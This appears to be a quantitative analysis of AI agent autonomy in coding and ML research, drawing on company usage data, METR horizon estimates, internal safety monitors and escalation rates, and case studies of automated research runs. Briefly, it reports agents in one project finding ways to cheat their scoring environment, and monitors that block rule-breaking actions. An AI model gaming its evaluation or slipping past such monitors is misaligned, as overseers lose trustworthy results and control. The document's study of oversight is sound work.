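Anthropic concludes that there is a significant deployment overhang, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. As evidence, it notes that the longest turns grew smoothly, without the jumps one would expect if new models alone were responsible, and that its own staff got better results with fewer interventions. It also compares METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly five hours, with the 99.9th percentile turn, which lasted about 42 minutes.

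The comparison with METR is the weakest of the three, and Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. Five hours is about seven times 42 minutes, so an agent that works seven times faster than METR's human testers would finish a five-hour task in a 42-minute turn. The longest turns could therefore already be at the limit of what the model does successfully half the time. Turns would have to be much shorter for an 80% chance of success, which METR estimates for tasks that take humans 27 minutes and would take the same agent just under four. The median turn of 45 seconds is well below that, so there may be an overhang in typical use, provided that people have longer tasks to give.

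Developers may often not want to specify a whole task at once. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of 11,579 sessions, which found that developers rarely specify a task fully at the start and instead refine it as they go. The Codex data fit this pattern, since the first request in a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work.

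Smooth growth is also only weak evidence that capability was not the cause. People switch to a new model over days or weeks and may need longer to trust it, so a sudden improvement could lead to a gradual rise in turn length. Jellyfish says that users need time to explore what a new model can do. Still, some releases seem to have had a visible effect. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, noted that the longest turns in Anthropic's chart rebounded with the release of Opus 4.6, and Jellyfish saw its jump with Opus 4.7.

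Changes in who uses the product can also move the 99.9th percentile. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, which Anthropic thinks may help explain the decline. Suppose two in every 1,000 turns by existing users last over 45 minutes, and newcomers, who never run turns that long, come to make up half of all turns. The share above 45 minutes falls to one in 1,000 and the 99.9th percentile drops to 45 minutes, even though existing users haven't changed what they do. Anthropic also suggests, as another possible reason for the decline, that people returned from the holidays to more tightly defined work.

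Faster models and subagents, by contrast, shorten turns because they finish the same work in less time. Anthropic's fast mode for Opus 4.6 generates text 2.5 times as quickly, which would cut a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes if the turn consisted entirely of generating text. The autumn rise may therefore understate how much more work people were delegating.

Product changes can reduce human involvement without lengthening runs, so run length alone can miss gains in autonomy. *Wink* (2026) reports a live A/B test of a system that detects when a coding agent is going wrong and corrects it automatically. With the system, engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session. Agents' running time per session also fell by 4.3%, though that could be chance (p = 0.073).

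Even if the overhang is real, people may have good reasons for it. ITmedia's *「AIエージェントに開発を任せ切れない」 “見えない実行コスト”が自律性を妨げる*, a Japanese news article, describes research firm SlashData's survey of 2,063 developers in the third quarter of 2026. Only 7% said that nothing limited the autonomy they gave agents, and 34% said that hard-to-predict costs limited it. SlashData concludes that developers worry less about whether agents can do the work than about controlling their access, changes and spending. This supports Anthropic's claim that ability isn't the main constraint, but developers wouldn't necessarily loosen these limits for a more capable model. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* similarly argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design choice, separate from capability. On that view, a gap between what agents could do alone and what people let them do isn't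 necessarily a problem.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic attributes the change to users shifting towards active monitoring.

Some of the change may reflect differences between heavy users and the rest that existed from the start. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Anthropic adds that new users begin with manual approval by default, and that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

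The rise in interruptions also depends on the denominator. The rate per hour of agent work is

interruptions per hour = share of turns interrupted × 60 ÷ turn length in minutes

Suppose a new user's turns last one minute and an experienced user's last five. If the new user interrupts 5% of turns and the experienced user 9%, the new user interrupts 0.05 × 60 = 3 times an hour and the experienced user 0.09 × 60 ÷ 5 = 1.08 times. The experienced user interrupts nearly twice as often per turn but almost two thirds less often per hour. The experienced user also sends only about 12 prompts an hour, compared with the new user's 60. Experienced users would interrupt more often per hour as well if their turns were less than 1.8 times as long as new users' turns.

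Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption in its Auto-review mode, where a classifier checks the agent's actions. This figure isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 5% to 9% because it measures whole chats rather than turns, and because the software interrupts the user rather than the other way around.

Counting only interruptions would also miss most of the corrections people make. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns, but after about 46% of turns they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. The 46% is approximate because a language model classified the prompts, and it agreed with human labels on only 79 of 100 test cases.

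In 14.7% of interruptions, the agent's last action was a request to leave planning mode and start work, though such requests make up only 0.1% of all tool calls. In these cases the user stopped the agent after its plan was ready but before it had changed any code.

The two studies disagree about how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude asked questions in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted it. They appear to count only questions that Claude asks through a dedicated tool, so they may miss questions at the end of an ordinary reply. If so, much of the disagreement could come from how the studies define a question.

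On the public API, Anthropic found human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds. Anthropic suggests the figure is lower for complex tasks because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because these tasks may come more often from experienced users. The sample consists of tool calls, and one long project can contribute thousands of them, so the 67% doesn't mean that people took part in two thirds of complex projects.

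### Should a person have to approve every action?

Anthropic argues that it is too early to mandate specific forms of oversight. It says that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that policymakers should instead ask whether people can effectively monitor agents and intervene. If every action needed approval, a typical Claude Code session of four turns with ten actions each would need 40 approvals, many of which might be two-second clicks.

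The habits of experienced users show what they find workable, but they don't establish that it is safe. Anthropic's study doesn't compare how much harm agents do under manual and automatic approval. A user who switches to automatic approval may have learned when the agent is reliable, or may be tired of approving each action.

Monitoring also fails when people don't notice that an agent needs them. *ParallelPilot* (2026) studied developers who ran several coding agents at once. They most reliably missed errors and requests for clarification, the signals that needed immediate attention. Some discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer to a question they hadn't seen. An agent that needs approval waits until someone responds, but one that has made a mistake may keep building on it. An inspector can also check whether someone gave approval, but would find it much harder to establish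 that someone was in a position to intervene.

These points weaken the case for relying on monitoring alone, but they don't justify 40 approvals a session. A narrower rule could require approval only for actions with serious consequences. Anthropic judged that 0.8% of API tool calls appeared irreversible. If the same share applied to Claude Code, a user would have to approve about one action every three sessions.

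Irreversibility would be a poor criterion for requiring approval in ML research, though, because leaking test data into training destroys nothing. A research team would do better to require approval for decisions a researcher would want to check anyway, such as the choice of data split.

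## What AI developers report about their own research

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic run agents on their companies' own systems, often for ML research, so each company can in principle see who started a session and what that person did next. Public usage logs lack this information. Neither company has published how far apart human touchpoints are, but both have published other figures, such as success rates and counts of running agents. Some of these figures can be used to set limits on that spacing.

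### OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays

OpenAI said in its September report that agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in mid-August 2026. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

At eight hours a day, 3.1 agent-workdays is 24.8 agent-hours. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this is a total for agents that can run at the same time, and it includes subagents. Very different days would produce roughly the same number:

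| One researcher's day | Agent-hours | Instructions from a person | Longest stretch without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent runs around the clock | 24 | 1 | 24 h |
| Three agents run from 9:00 to 17:00 | 24 | 3 | 8 h |
| A person starts 50 half-hour runs | 25 | 50 | 30 min |
| One agent starts 50 subagents at once, for half an hour each | 25 | 1 | 30 min |

The ratio is also an average across researchers whose use of agents varies widely. The median researcher uses more than $600 of model time a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the 90th percentile is above $7,000. If 10% of researchers ran 20 agent-workdays each and the other 90% ran 1.2, the average would still be 3.1, even though most researchers kept little more than one agent busy.

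OpenAI uses "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so some of the 3.1 agent-workdays are not research in the narrow sense. According to OpenAI's staff, agents are especially good at troubleshooting internal research infrastructure, and one team has stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments. An agent that can repair a failed job doesn't have to stop and wait for an engineer, so its runs can get longer even if its scientific judgement stays the same.

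It's also unclear how much of the runtime agents spend waiting. OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens by type of research work and found that monitoring training runs was one of the categories that had grown notably since January, while high-level planning remained a minimal share. OpenAI doesn't say whether the total runtime includes the hours an agent spends waiting for a job to finish.

More researchers now run four or more agents at once, measured by each person's peak for the day. Someone whose single agent launches three subagents for five minutes therefore counts as running four. The increase is good evidence that more work happens in parallel, but weaker evidence that people divide their attention among four agents for hours at a time.

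### Interventions in successful tasks

OpenAI also estimated that, over roughly the first half of 2026, people intervened at least once in more than half of its agents' successful tasks in the 4–8 hour category. The category is based on how long the work would take a human, so the agents may have finished much sooner.

An AI agent classified the outcomes. OpenAI counted only tasks whose actual outcome it could determine, and left out those with uncertain classifications. It also dropped chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

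Leaving out uncertain outcomes could change the success rate a lot. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 50 clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain. The published rate would be 50 ÷ 70 = 71%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. The problem is probably worse for long research tasks, because it is easier to tell whether a script runs than whether an analysis is right. The effect on the intervention rate is harder to guess. A researcher's correction may make an outcome clear, in which case the remaining tasks would overstate how often researchers step in.

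The "more than half" figure also covers only successful tasks. Researchers may have intervened more often in tasks that failed, or they may have abandoned some of them without stepping in.

Even so, the figure gives a rough limit on the spacing of interventions. If they arrive at a constant rate, and half of tasks with a typical length of 5.7 hours have none, then

average spacing = 5.7 ÷ ln 2 = 8.2 hours of human work

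Since more than half of the tasks had an intervention, the true time between interventions must be shorter. An agent that works five times as fast as a person would do 8.2 hours of human work in about an hour and forty minutes, plus any time spent waiting for jobs to finish. Human input of any kind would come more often than interventions alone, because people also answer questions and approve actions.

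OpenAI announced in the same report that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could meet this definition even if a person corrected its work several times a day.

### An unaided horizon of 15 minutes

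Ramez Naam estimates from OpenAI's chart of success and intervention rates that the 80% horizon without human help stayed near 15 minutes. The estimate relies on plotted points because OpenAI's text doesn't state any success rates, but two of the company's other figures make a horizon of about 15 minutes plausible.

More than half of the agents' successes on 4–8 hour tasks needed an intervention. Even if agents had succeeded at every task of that length, they would have completed fewer than half without help. Their unaided 50% horizon was therefore below that range, at least on average over the period.

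The second is OpenAI's later estimate that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026. A METR-style logistic curve can pass through both 80% at 15 minutes and 46% at 2.8 hours, the range's logarithmic midpoint. Its slope (β) is 0.64, close to the 0.58 for Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks, and its 50% horizon is about 2 hours and 10 minutes. The two estimates cover different months, so the fit shows only that Naam's 15 minutes isn't wildly inconsistent with OpenAI's figure.

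METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview is about 4 hours, sixteen times OpenAI's figure of 15 minutes. Part of the difference may come from whose working time is used, since METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long one of the company's own researchers would need, its 15 minutes would be between 75 minutes and 4.5 hours on METR's scale, which could account for most or all of the gap.

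METR's agents also never get help, but a researcher at OpenAI may step in to save a few minutes or because she has changed her mind, even though the agent would have succeeded without her. If she does that in one 15-minute task out of ten, the agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. METR's tasks also come with complete instructions and a fixed scoring method, while a researcher's request may have neither.

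These differences don't easily explain a flat line. If METR's horizons double every four months, dividing them all by ten would not change that rate. Something about the tasks or the interventions would have to change over the same months. For example, researchers may have given agents harder work as the agents improved. OpenAI reports that its staff increasingly delegate higher-level tasks, and two tasks that would each take a person an hour can differ greatly in how well the request specifies them.

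An agent can also get better at long tasks without becoming more reliable on short ones, leaving its 80% horizon flat. If that horizon stays at 15 minutes while β falls from 1 to 0.64, the 50% horizon rises from one hour to over two. This would fit OpenAI's statement that success rates generally rose across several task lengths between January and July, though those rates include successes with human help. Naam's figure would still give a researcher more reason for caution when deciding when to check an agent's work, because a better chance of finishing a four-hour task doesn't make it safer to skip the first check.

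### Fewer corrections at Anthropic

Anthropic has published internal figures over a longer period, but in several units. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025) compared Claude Code transcripts from the company's staff in February and August 2025. The longest series of tool calls without human input in each transcript rose from an average of 9.8 calls to 21.2, and the average number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Anthropic's later study of agent autonomy found that human interventions per internal session fell from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December.

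The two studies' figures can't be joined into a single decline from February to December because they differ in August, the month they share. The first study has 4.1 human messages per transcript, and the second has 5.4 interventions per session. People can interrupt an agent without writing anything, but they would have to do so very often to produce that difference. The studies probably sampled different sessions or counted different things.

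The fall from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session is good evidence that sessions needed less correction, particularly as staff got better results over the same months. It doesn't show whether the agents ran longer between interventions, because that time would have stayed the same if sessions had become 39% shorter.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that the rate at which staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude mid-task had been falling steadily for a year, even on the most open-ended problems. It doesn't give that rate, but it charts the share of successful sessions, counting a session as successful only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, this share rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026.

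Anthropic's result looks much better than OpenAI's, in which most of the successful 4–8 hour tasks needed help, but the two companies measure different things. Anthropic groups tasks by how open-ended they are, not how long they take, and scores sessions rather than whole projects. A long project may need several sessions. If it takes four, and each has an independent 76% chance of needing no correction, the whole project has about a 33% chance (0.76⁴) of needing none.

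A Claude model also judged the sessions, using only what the record contains. If an engineer gives up on Claude's version and rewrites the code in another program, the session may look like one that needed no correction. Anthropic adds that short-term changes in the success rate can reflect changes in the work people give Claude.

One example in the same piece comes close to a timed research run. A routine software upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, changing one environment setting at a time, until it found the debugging flag responsible. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally have taken two to three days.

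If a person works eight-hour days, Claude was 8 to 12 times as fast. Anthropic doesn't say whether the engineer wrote to Claude during those two hours. The task also suited an agent, because each test had a clear result and a wrong guess did little harm. An employee quoted elsewhere in the piece says Claude worked "with pretty minimal help from me" for one to two days, though that may still mean several messages.

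### Review after the work, and whether steering helps

Anthropic's figures suggest that some human attention has shifted to reviewing code at the end of the work, where session counts would miss it. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck as a result. If engineers spent the same total time on review as before, each line would get an eighth as much review time.

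In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's API. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. Anthropic doesn't say how closely anyone read the fixes. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken about 133 hours, or nearly 17 eight-hour days.

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they can be merged. In a test on past changes, Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, which its human engineers had let through.

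Reducing human intervention would do less harm if the agent chose next steps as well as the researcher. Anthropic compared the two using real Claude Code sessions from early 2026 in which a researcher had taken a detour while investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It showed a model the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Across 129 such moments, it rated Claude Opus 4.5's step better 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64%.

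Anthropic had picked moments at which the researcher's choice could have been better, so these percentages don't compare Claude with an ordinary research decision. On 127 other moments, where the person's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both results hold for Mythos Preview, its suggestion would be the better one more than half the time only if over two thirds of a researcher's decisions were of the weaker kind:

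0.64f + 0.20(1 − f) > 0.5 when f > 0.68

These results give some support to the idea that an intervention can send good work off course. They also suggest that removing all interventions would be a mistake. It would help to know in advance when an intervention will help and when it will do harm, but Anthropic could tell only because the sessions were over.

### The R&D Automation Index

Anthropic measures AI's share of its research with a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. Its scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a US database that breaks jobs into tasks. Epoch's researchers listed over sixty tasks done at AI companies, in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. They rated how far current AI automates each one.

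| Level | AI's role | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | All the work |
| 1 | Marginal | All the work, with an occasional lookup or polish |
| 2 | Assists | Drives most of the work and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Directs closely, makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Leads | Makes a high-level request, supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | Little or nothing |

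Anthropic classified 26% of its AI research and development as level 4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint reports that more than 90% was at level 3 or 4, and none was at level 5. So about two thirds was still at level 3, where a person closely directs the agent.

By definition, a level 4 task involves a human at least twice, to request the work and to approve the result. If the agent takes six hours, the task goes without human involvement for at most those six hours plus the wait for approval. Level 5 tasks have no such limit, so the step from level 4 to level 5 matters more for unattended work than the step from level 3 to level 4. So far, Anthropic hasn't reported any level 5 work.

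Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. Anthropic had its own models rate the work, based on Slack messages and other internal documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges risks in using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Even if the models aren't biased in Claude's favour, these records may leave out much of the supervision. A researcher might correct an agent fifteen times in her terminal and then write on Slack that Claude ran the sweep and the results are in. A model that saw only the message could easily rate the work level 4 when it was level 3.

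The jump from under 1% to 26% also depends on where level 4 begins. If a quarter of the work was just below level 4 in February, a small change in habits, such as checking a draft once instead of twice, could have moved all of it up to level 4 by August. The time between checks may therefore have grown much less than the share of work that Claude leads.

### Thirty thousand agents and fifty escalations

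Anthropic also reported how much agents run on its most-used internal platform and how often its monitoring systems call on a person. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time. Besides the monitor that screens actions in advance, a second one examines transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, of which about 50 go to a human, according to Mint. That gives

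30,000 agents × 168 hours = about 5 million agent-hours a week

5 million ÷ 50 = about 100,000 agent-hours per human escalation

One agent would have to work nonstop for more than eleven years to reach 100,000 hours. The same method gives the frequency of the other monitoring events, if all the figures describe the same agents.

| Event | Published figure | Agent-hours per event |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags a transcript for more automated review | About 100,000 a week | 50 |
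| The monitor blocks an action | 1 in 47,000 of over a billion decisions in August | About 1,000 |
| A case goes to a human | About 50 a week | 100,000 |

The 100,000 agent-hours don't measure how long Anthropic's researchers leave their agents alone. The monitors look for dangerous behaviour, so the 50 escalations don't include the times a researcher tells an agent to try a lower learning rate, answers its question or rejects its conclusion.

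If, hypothetically, 1,000 researchers each contacted their agents 20 times a day, five days a week, there would be 100,000 ordinary contacts a week. That is one for every 50 agent-hours, and 2,000 times the number of escalations. Users would see a shorter gap in clock time, because chains contain agents that work in parallel. If a typical chain had 25 agents running at once, 50 agent-hours would pass in two hours.

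Anthropic's figures also allow a rough estimate of transcript length. Business Today reports that the second monitor flags one to two transcripts in every thousand. If that amounts to 100,000 a week, there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and dividing 5 million agent-hours among them gives an average of three to six minutes each. This estimate is too low if the second monitor covers more agents than the 30,000, and many of the transcripts may belong to subagents or to sessions that a script started. Still, it suggests that the 30,000 agents are not each running without a break all day. Most of the activity could consist of short pieces, as in the public logs, but the published counts don't show how those pieces fit into chains.

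### METR's assessment and later updates

An outside group has now examined some of Anthropic's internal evidence. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR reviewed the company's data and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Human researchers remained in control, and much of the acceleration came from their using AI as a research assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

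Research can speed up a great deal even when humans step in often. A person who directs ten agents and corrects each of them every half hour may get far more done than one who leaves a single agent alone for a day. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These self-reports come from informal polls and interviews, and Anthropic has warned that developers tend to overestimate such gains. A person could also reach the same multiple with frequent or rare check-ins, so the figure doesn't show how long the agents worked unsupervised.

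METR's plausible range for the speed-up in Anthropic's AI R&D is 1.3 to 3 times, and its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic, which could remove confidential information before publication, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could help others go faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He promised a report with the company's own analysis in the following weeks.

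In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also disagreed in part with Anthropic's public risk report from August. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic said that it didn't consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met a threshold in its safety policy that concerns AI doubling the pace of progress, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

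That threshold measures pace, so a company could cross it even if its researchers spoke to their agents every ten minutes. In November, OpenAI published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, had improved over time during the first stage of training, and urged other companies to do the same, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Perplexity can also show how fast models are improving, but not how much of the work people did. OpenAI's *the work now within reach*, a post about the business value of agents, repeats the company's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays, still using the mid-August data.

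Anthropic has suggested that other developers publish measurements like its own, though it recognises that there is no standard method. A figure from Google DeepMind or Meta could be compared with Anthropic's 3.3 interventions per session only if both companies counted the same acts and ended sessions in the same way. Outside evaluators might settle such questions before developers agree on a standard. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed several groups of evaluators in the company, with access comparable to its own employees'. With the raw session records, they could link sessions into chains and calculate how long each chain ran without a person stepping in.

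## Case reports of long unattended research runs

Unlike company-wide averages, reports on single projects can show how many agents took part, how long each attempt lasted, what happened when an agent stopped, and whether the result proved valid. Four ML research projects from 2026 are reported in enough detail to compare, although only one report includes the number of human interventions during the run.

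### Weak models supervising stronger ones

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. To study this with today's models, researchers have a weak model label training examples for a stronger one, and measure how close the stronger model gets to the score it would reach with correct labels:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

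If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and a student trained on correct labels would get 80%, a student that gets 70% has recovered half the gap.

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in which Claude agents looked for better weak-to-strong training methods. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% within five days. Each agent had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction, and they shared findings and code. A remote server held the correct answers and returned a score for every submission.

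The project's widely quoted figure of 800 hours is the total for all nine agents, an average of 89 hours each. Nine agents running nonstop for five days would have worked 1,080 hours, so some must have finished early or been switched off for part of the time. Each training run took less than two hours, so an agent could run dozens of experiments in 89 hours. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day for seven days, they put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total.

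Wen and colleagues' account suggests that people did more than set the direction, which Anthropic later described as the only meaningful human role. People chose the problem, built the datasets and the scoring, and tried to patch the environment when agents found ways to cheat. They also had a dashboard for watching experiments and launching new ones. Nobody has published when they used the dashboard or made the patches, so the longest stretch without human involvement could be anything from a few hours to five days.

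The agents' best method also worked on new data, recovering 94% of the gap on maths problems and 47% on coding problems. Their second-best recovered 75% on maths but made the student worse on coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training system, produced a half-point improvement, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement says this trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it used one that had recovered 78% of the gap. The method that recovered 97% has apparently not been tried in production.

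### Autoresearch and its five-minute experiments

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, released a much simpler system called autoresearch in March 2026. It has three main files. The first prepares the data and calculates the score, and the agent may not edit it. The second is a training program of about 630 lines, and the agent may edit any part of it. The third contains plain English instructions that a person writes and revises.

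The agent first trains the unmodified program to get a baseline. As Data Science Dojo and VibeCodeHQ describe it, the agent then repeats the following steps:

1. Change the training program.
2. Train a model for five minutes and send the output to a log file.
3. Read two numbers from the log, the validation score and the peak memory use.
4. Keep the change as the new starting point if the score improved, and undo it if not.

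The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. The instructions tell the agent to loop forever, so it lacks the usual reasons to stop and ask for input. Each experiment takes five minutes, so the agent can run about 12 an hour, or roughly 100 overnight, according to Garry's List.

Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy let the agent run for two days. It tried 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. When he applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, that model trained 11% faster.

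Seven hundred five-minute experiments would take 58 hours one after another, so they don't fit into two days. Some probably ended early, because the program aborts when the loss explodes, or Karpathy may have used several GPUs or a different time limit. Without those details, we can't calculate the agent's working time from the number of experiments. Fortune's account also omits how often he checked on the agent.

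The keep-or-discard rule will also keep some changes that only got lucky. Suppose none of the 700 changes made any real difference and scores varied purely by chance. The first experiment would have a one-in-two chance of beating the baseline, the second a one-in-three chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on:

expected false improvements = 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 = 6.1

An agent that made no useful changes would therefore report about six improvements on average. This agent reported 20, well above that. The speed-up on a larger model is even better evidence, because the agent had not used that model to select its changes. But a few of the 20 changes may well contribute nothing.

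### A new session for every method

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives more detail about how its runs were set up. The agents, which run Claude Opus 4.8, try to train faults out of small open models. The ten faults include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

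Five agents work on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours, stopping earlier if their scores level off. Each agent reads a shared literature survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, chooses a method and writes a short paper describing it, without results. A monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and blocks methods that break the rules, such as training on test data. The agent then trains the model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scores it. The harness starts a new session for the next method, with a file of what the agent has already tried.

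Chen and colleagues mention roughly 150 scored methods per fault, or 30 per agent. Over 48 hours, that averages at most 1.6 hours per session. Training takes about half an hour of each session and scoring takes up to another half hour, so the agent could spend most of its time waiting.

On all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. That comparison favors the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not test it, while the agents could try again after every failure. Chen and colleagues also point out that taking the best of about 150 noisy scores biases the result upwards.

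Two further experiments ran for longer. In one, twelve agents spent a week on a model with 32 billion parameters and another twelve spent a week on one with 72 billion, up to 2,016 agent-hours per model. Each group worked on all ten faults at once. In the other, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 tested over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set brought the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

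It's unclear how much these agents gain from human direction at the start. Wen and colleagues' agents did much better when each had a different starting direction. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs with a researcher's idea, and those runs did no better than 30 without one. The kind of guidance may explain the difference, since Wen and colleagues gave vague directions and Chen and colleagues gave specific proposals. Wen and colleagues also found specific ideas less useful than vague ones, though the specific ideas they tested came from Claude.

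### Two papers that the experts rejected

In all three projects, software could score the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that software could not score. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave it to an agent without the paper. The agent had to write its own paper, which an author of the original then reviewed. One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated and controlled by editing its weights. The other was how to build an alarm that detects when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data.

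Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 on OpenClaw, an open-source harness, and had $3,000 for model use plus a GPU budget. The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented GPU machines kept crashing, one agent traced the crashes to a missing directory. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix.

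The personality paper scored 2 and the alarm paper scored 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agent that wrote the alarm paper had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal from inside the model could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

Both agents gave up on their best ideas too soon. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The alarm agent tried six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours and did not change direction again. AI reviewers repeatedly said the drafts weren't good enough, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents used less than half of their model budget.

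Kirgis and colleagues report three interventions. They fixed a harness bug that crashed sessions, extended the deadline from five days to six, and asked for a more readable draft. After the fix, the harness automatically opened a new session whenever the bug occurred, which happened five times in the personality run and 14 times in the other run.

In the alarm run, the extension came about 119 hours after the start. If the bug fix was the only earlier intervention, the agent worked or sat idle for at least 59 hours without one, either before the fix or between the fix and the extension. The agent had declared its work finished about two and a half hours before the extension, so it was probably idle for part of the six days. People may have looked at the work more often than they intervened, since one of the reviewers commented on the agent's narrowing hypotheses in a progress report.

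A repeat of the alarm project used GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This time, if the agent stopped with time and money left, a loop sent it a review of its draft, written by another copy of the model, and restarted it. The agent spent the full $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes. The earlier six-day run had spent about $1,230 on model use, less than half as much.

### The four projects compared

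The figures for Kirgis and colleagues are for each of their two main runs, and those for Chen and colleagues are for each of the ten faults. "Up to" marks a limit calculated from the time allowed.

| | Wen and colleagues | Autoresearch | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 5 days | 2 days | 6 days | Up to 2 days |
| Agents | 9 | 1 | 1, plus subagents | 5 |
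| Total agent-hours | 800 | About 48 | Up to 144, plus subagents | Up to 240 |
| Length of one attempt | Under 2 h of training | 5 min of training | Varied | About 30 min of training, up to 1.6 h in all |
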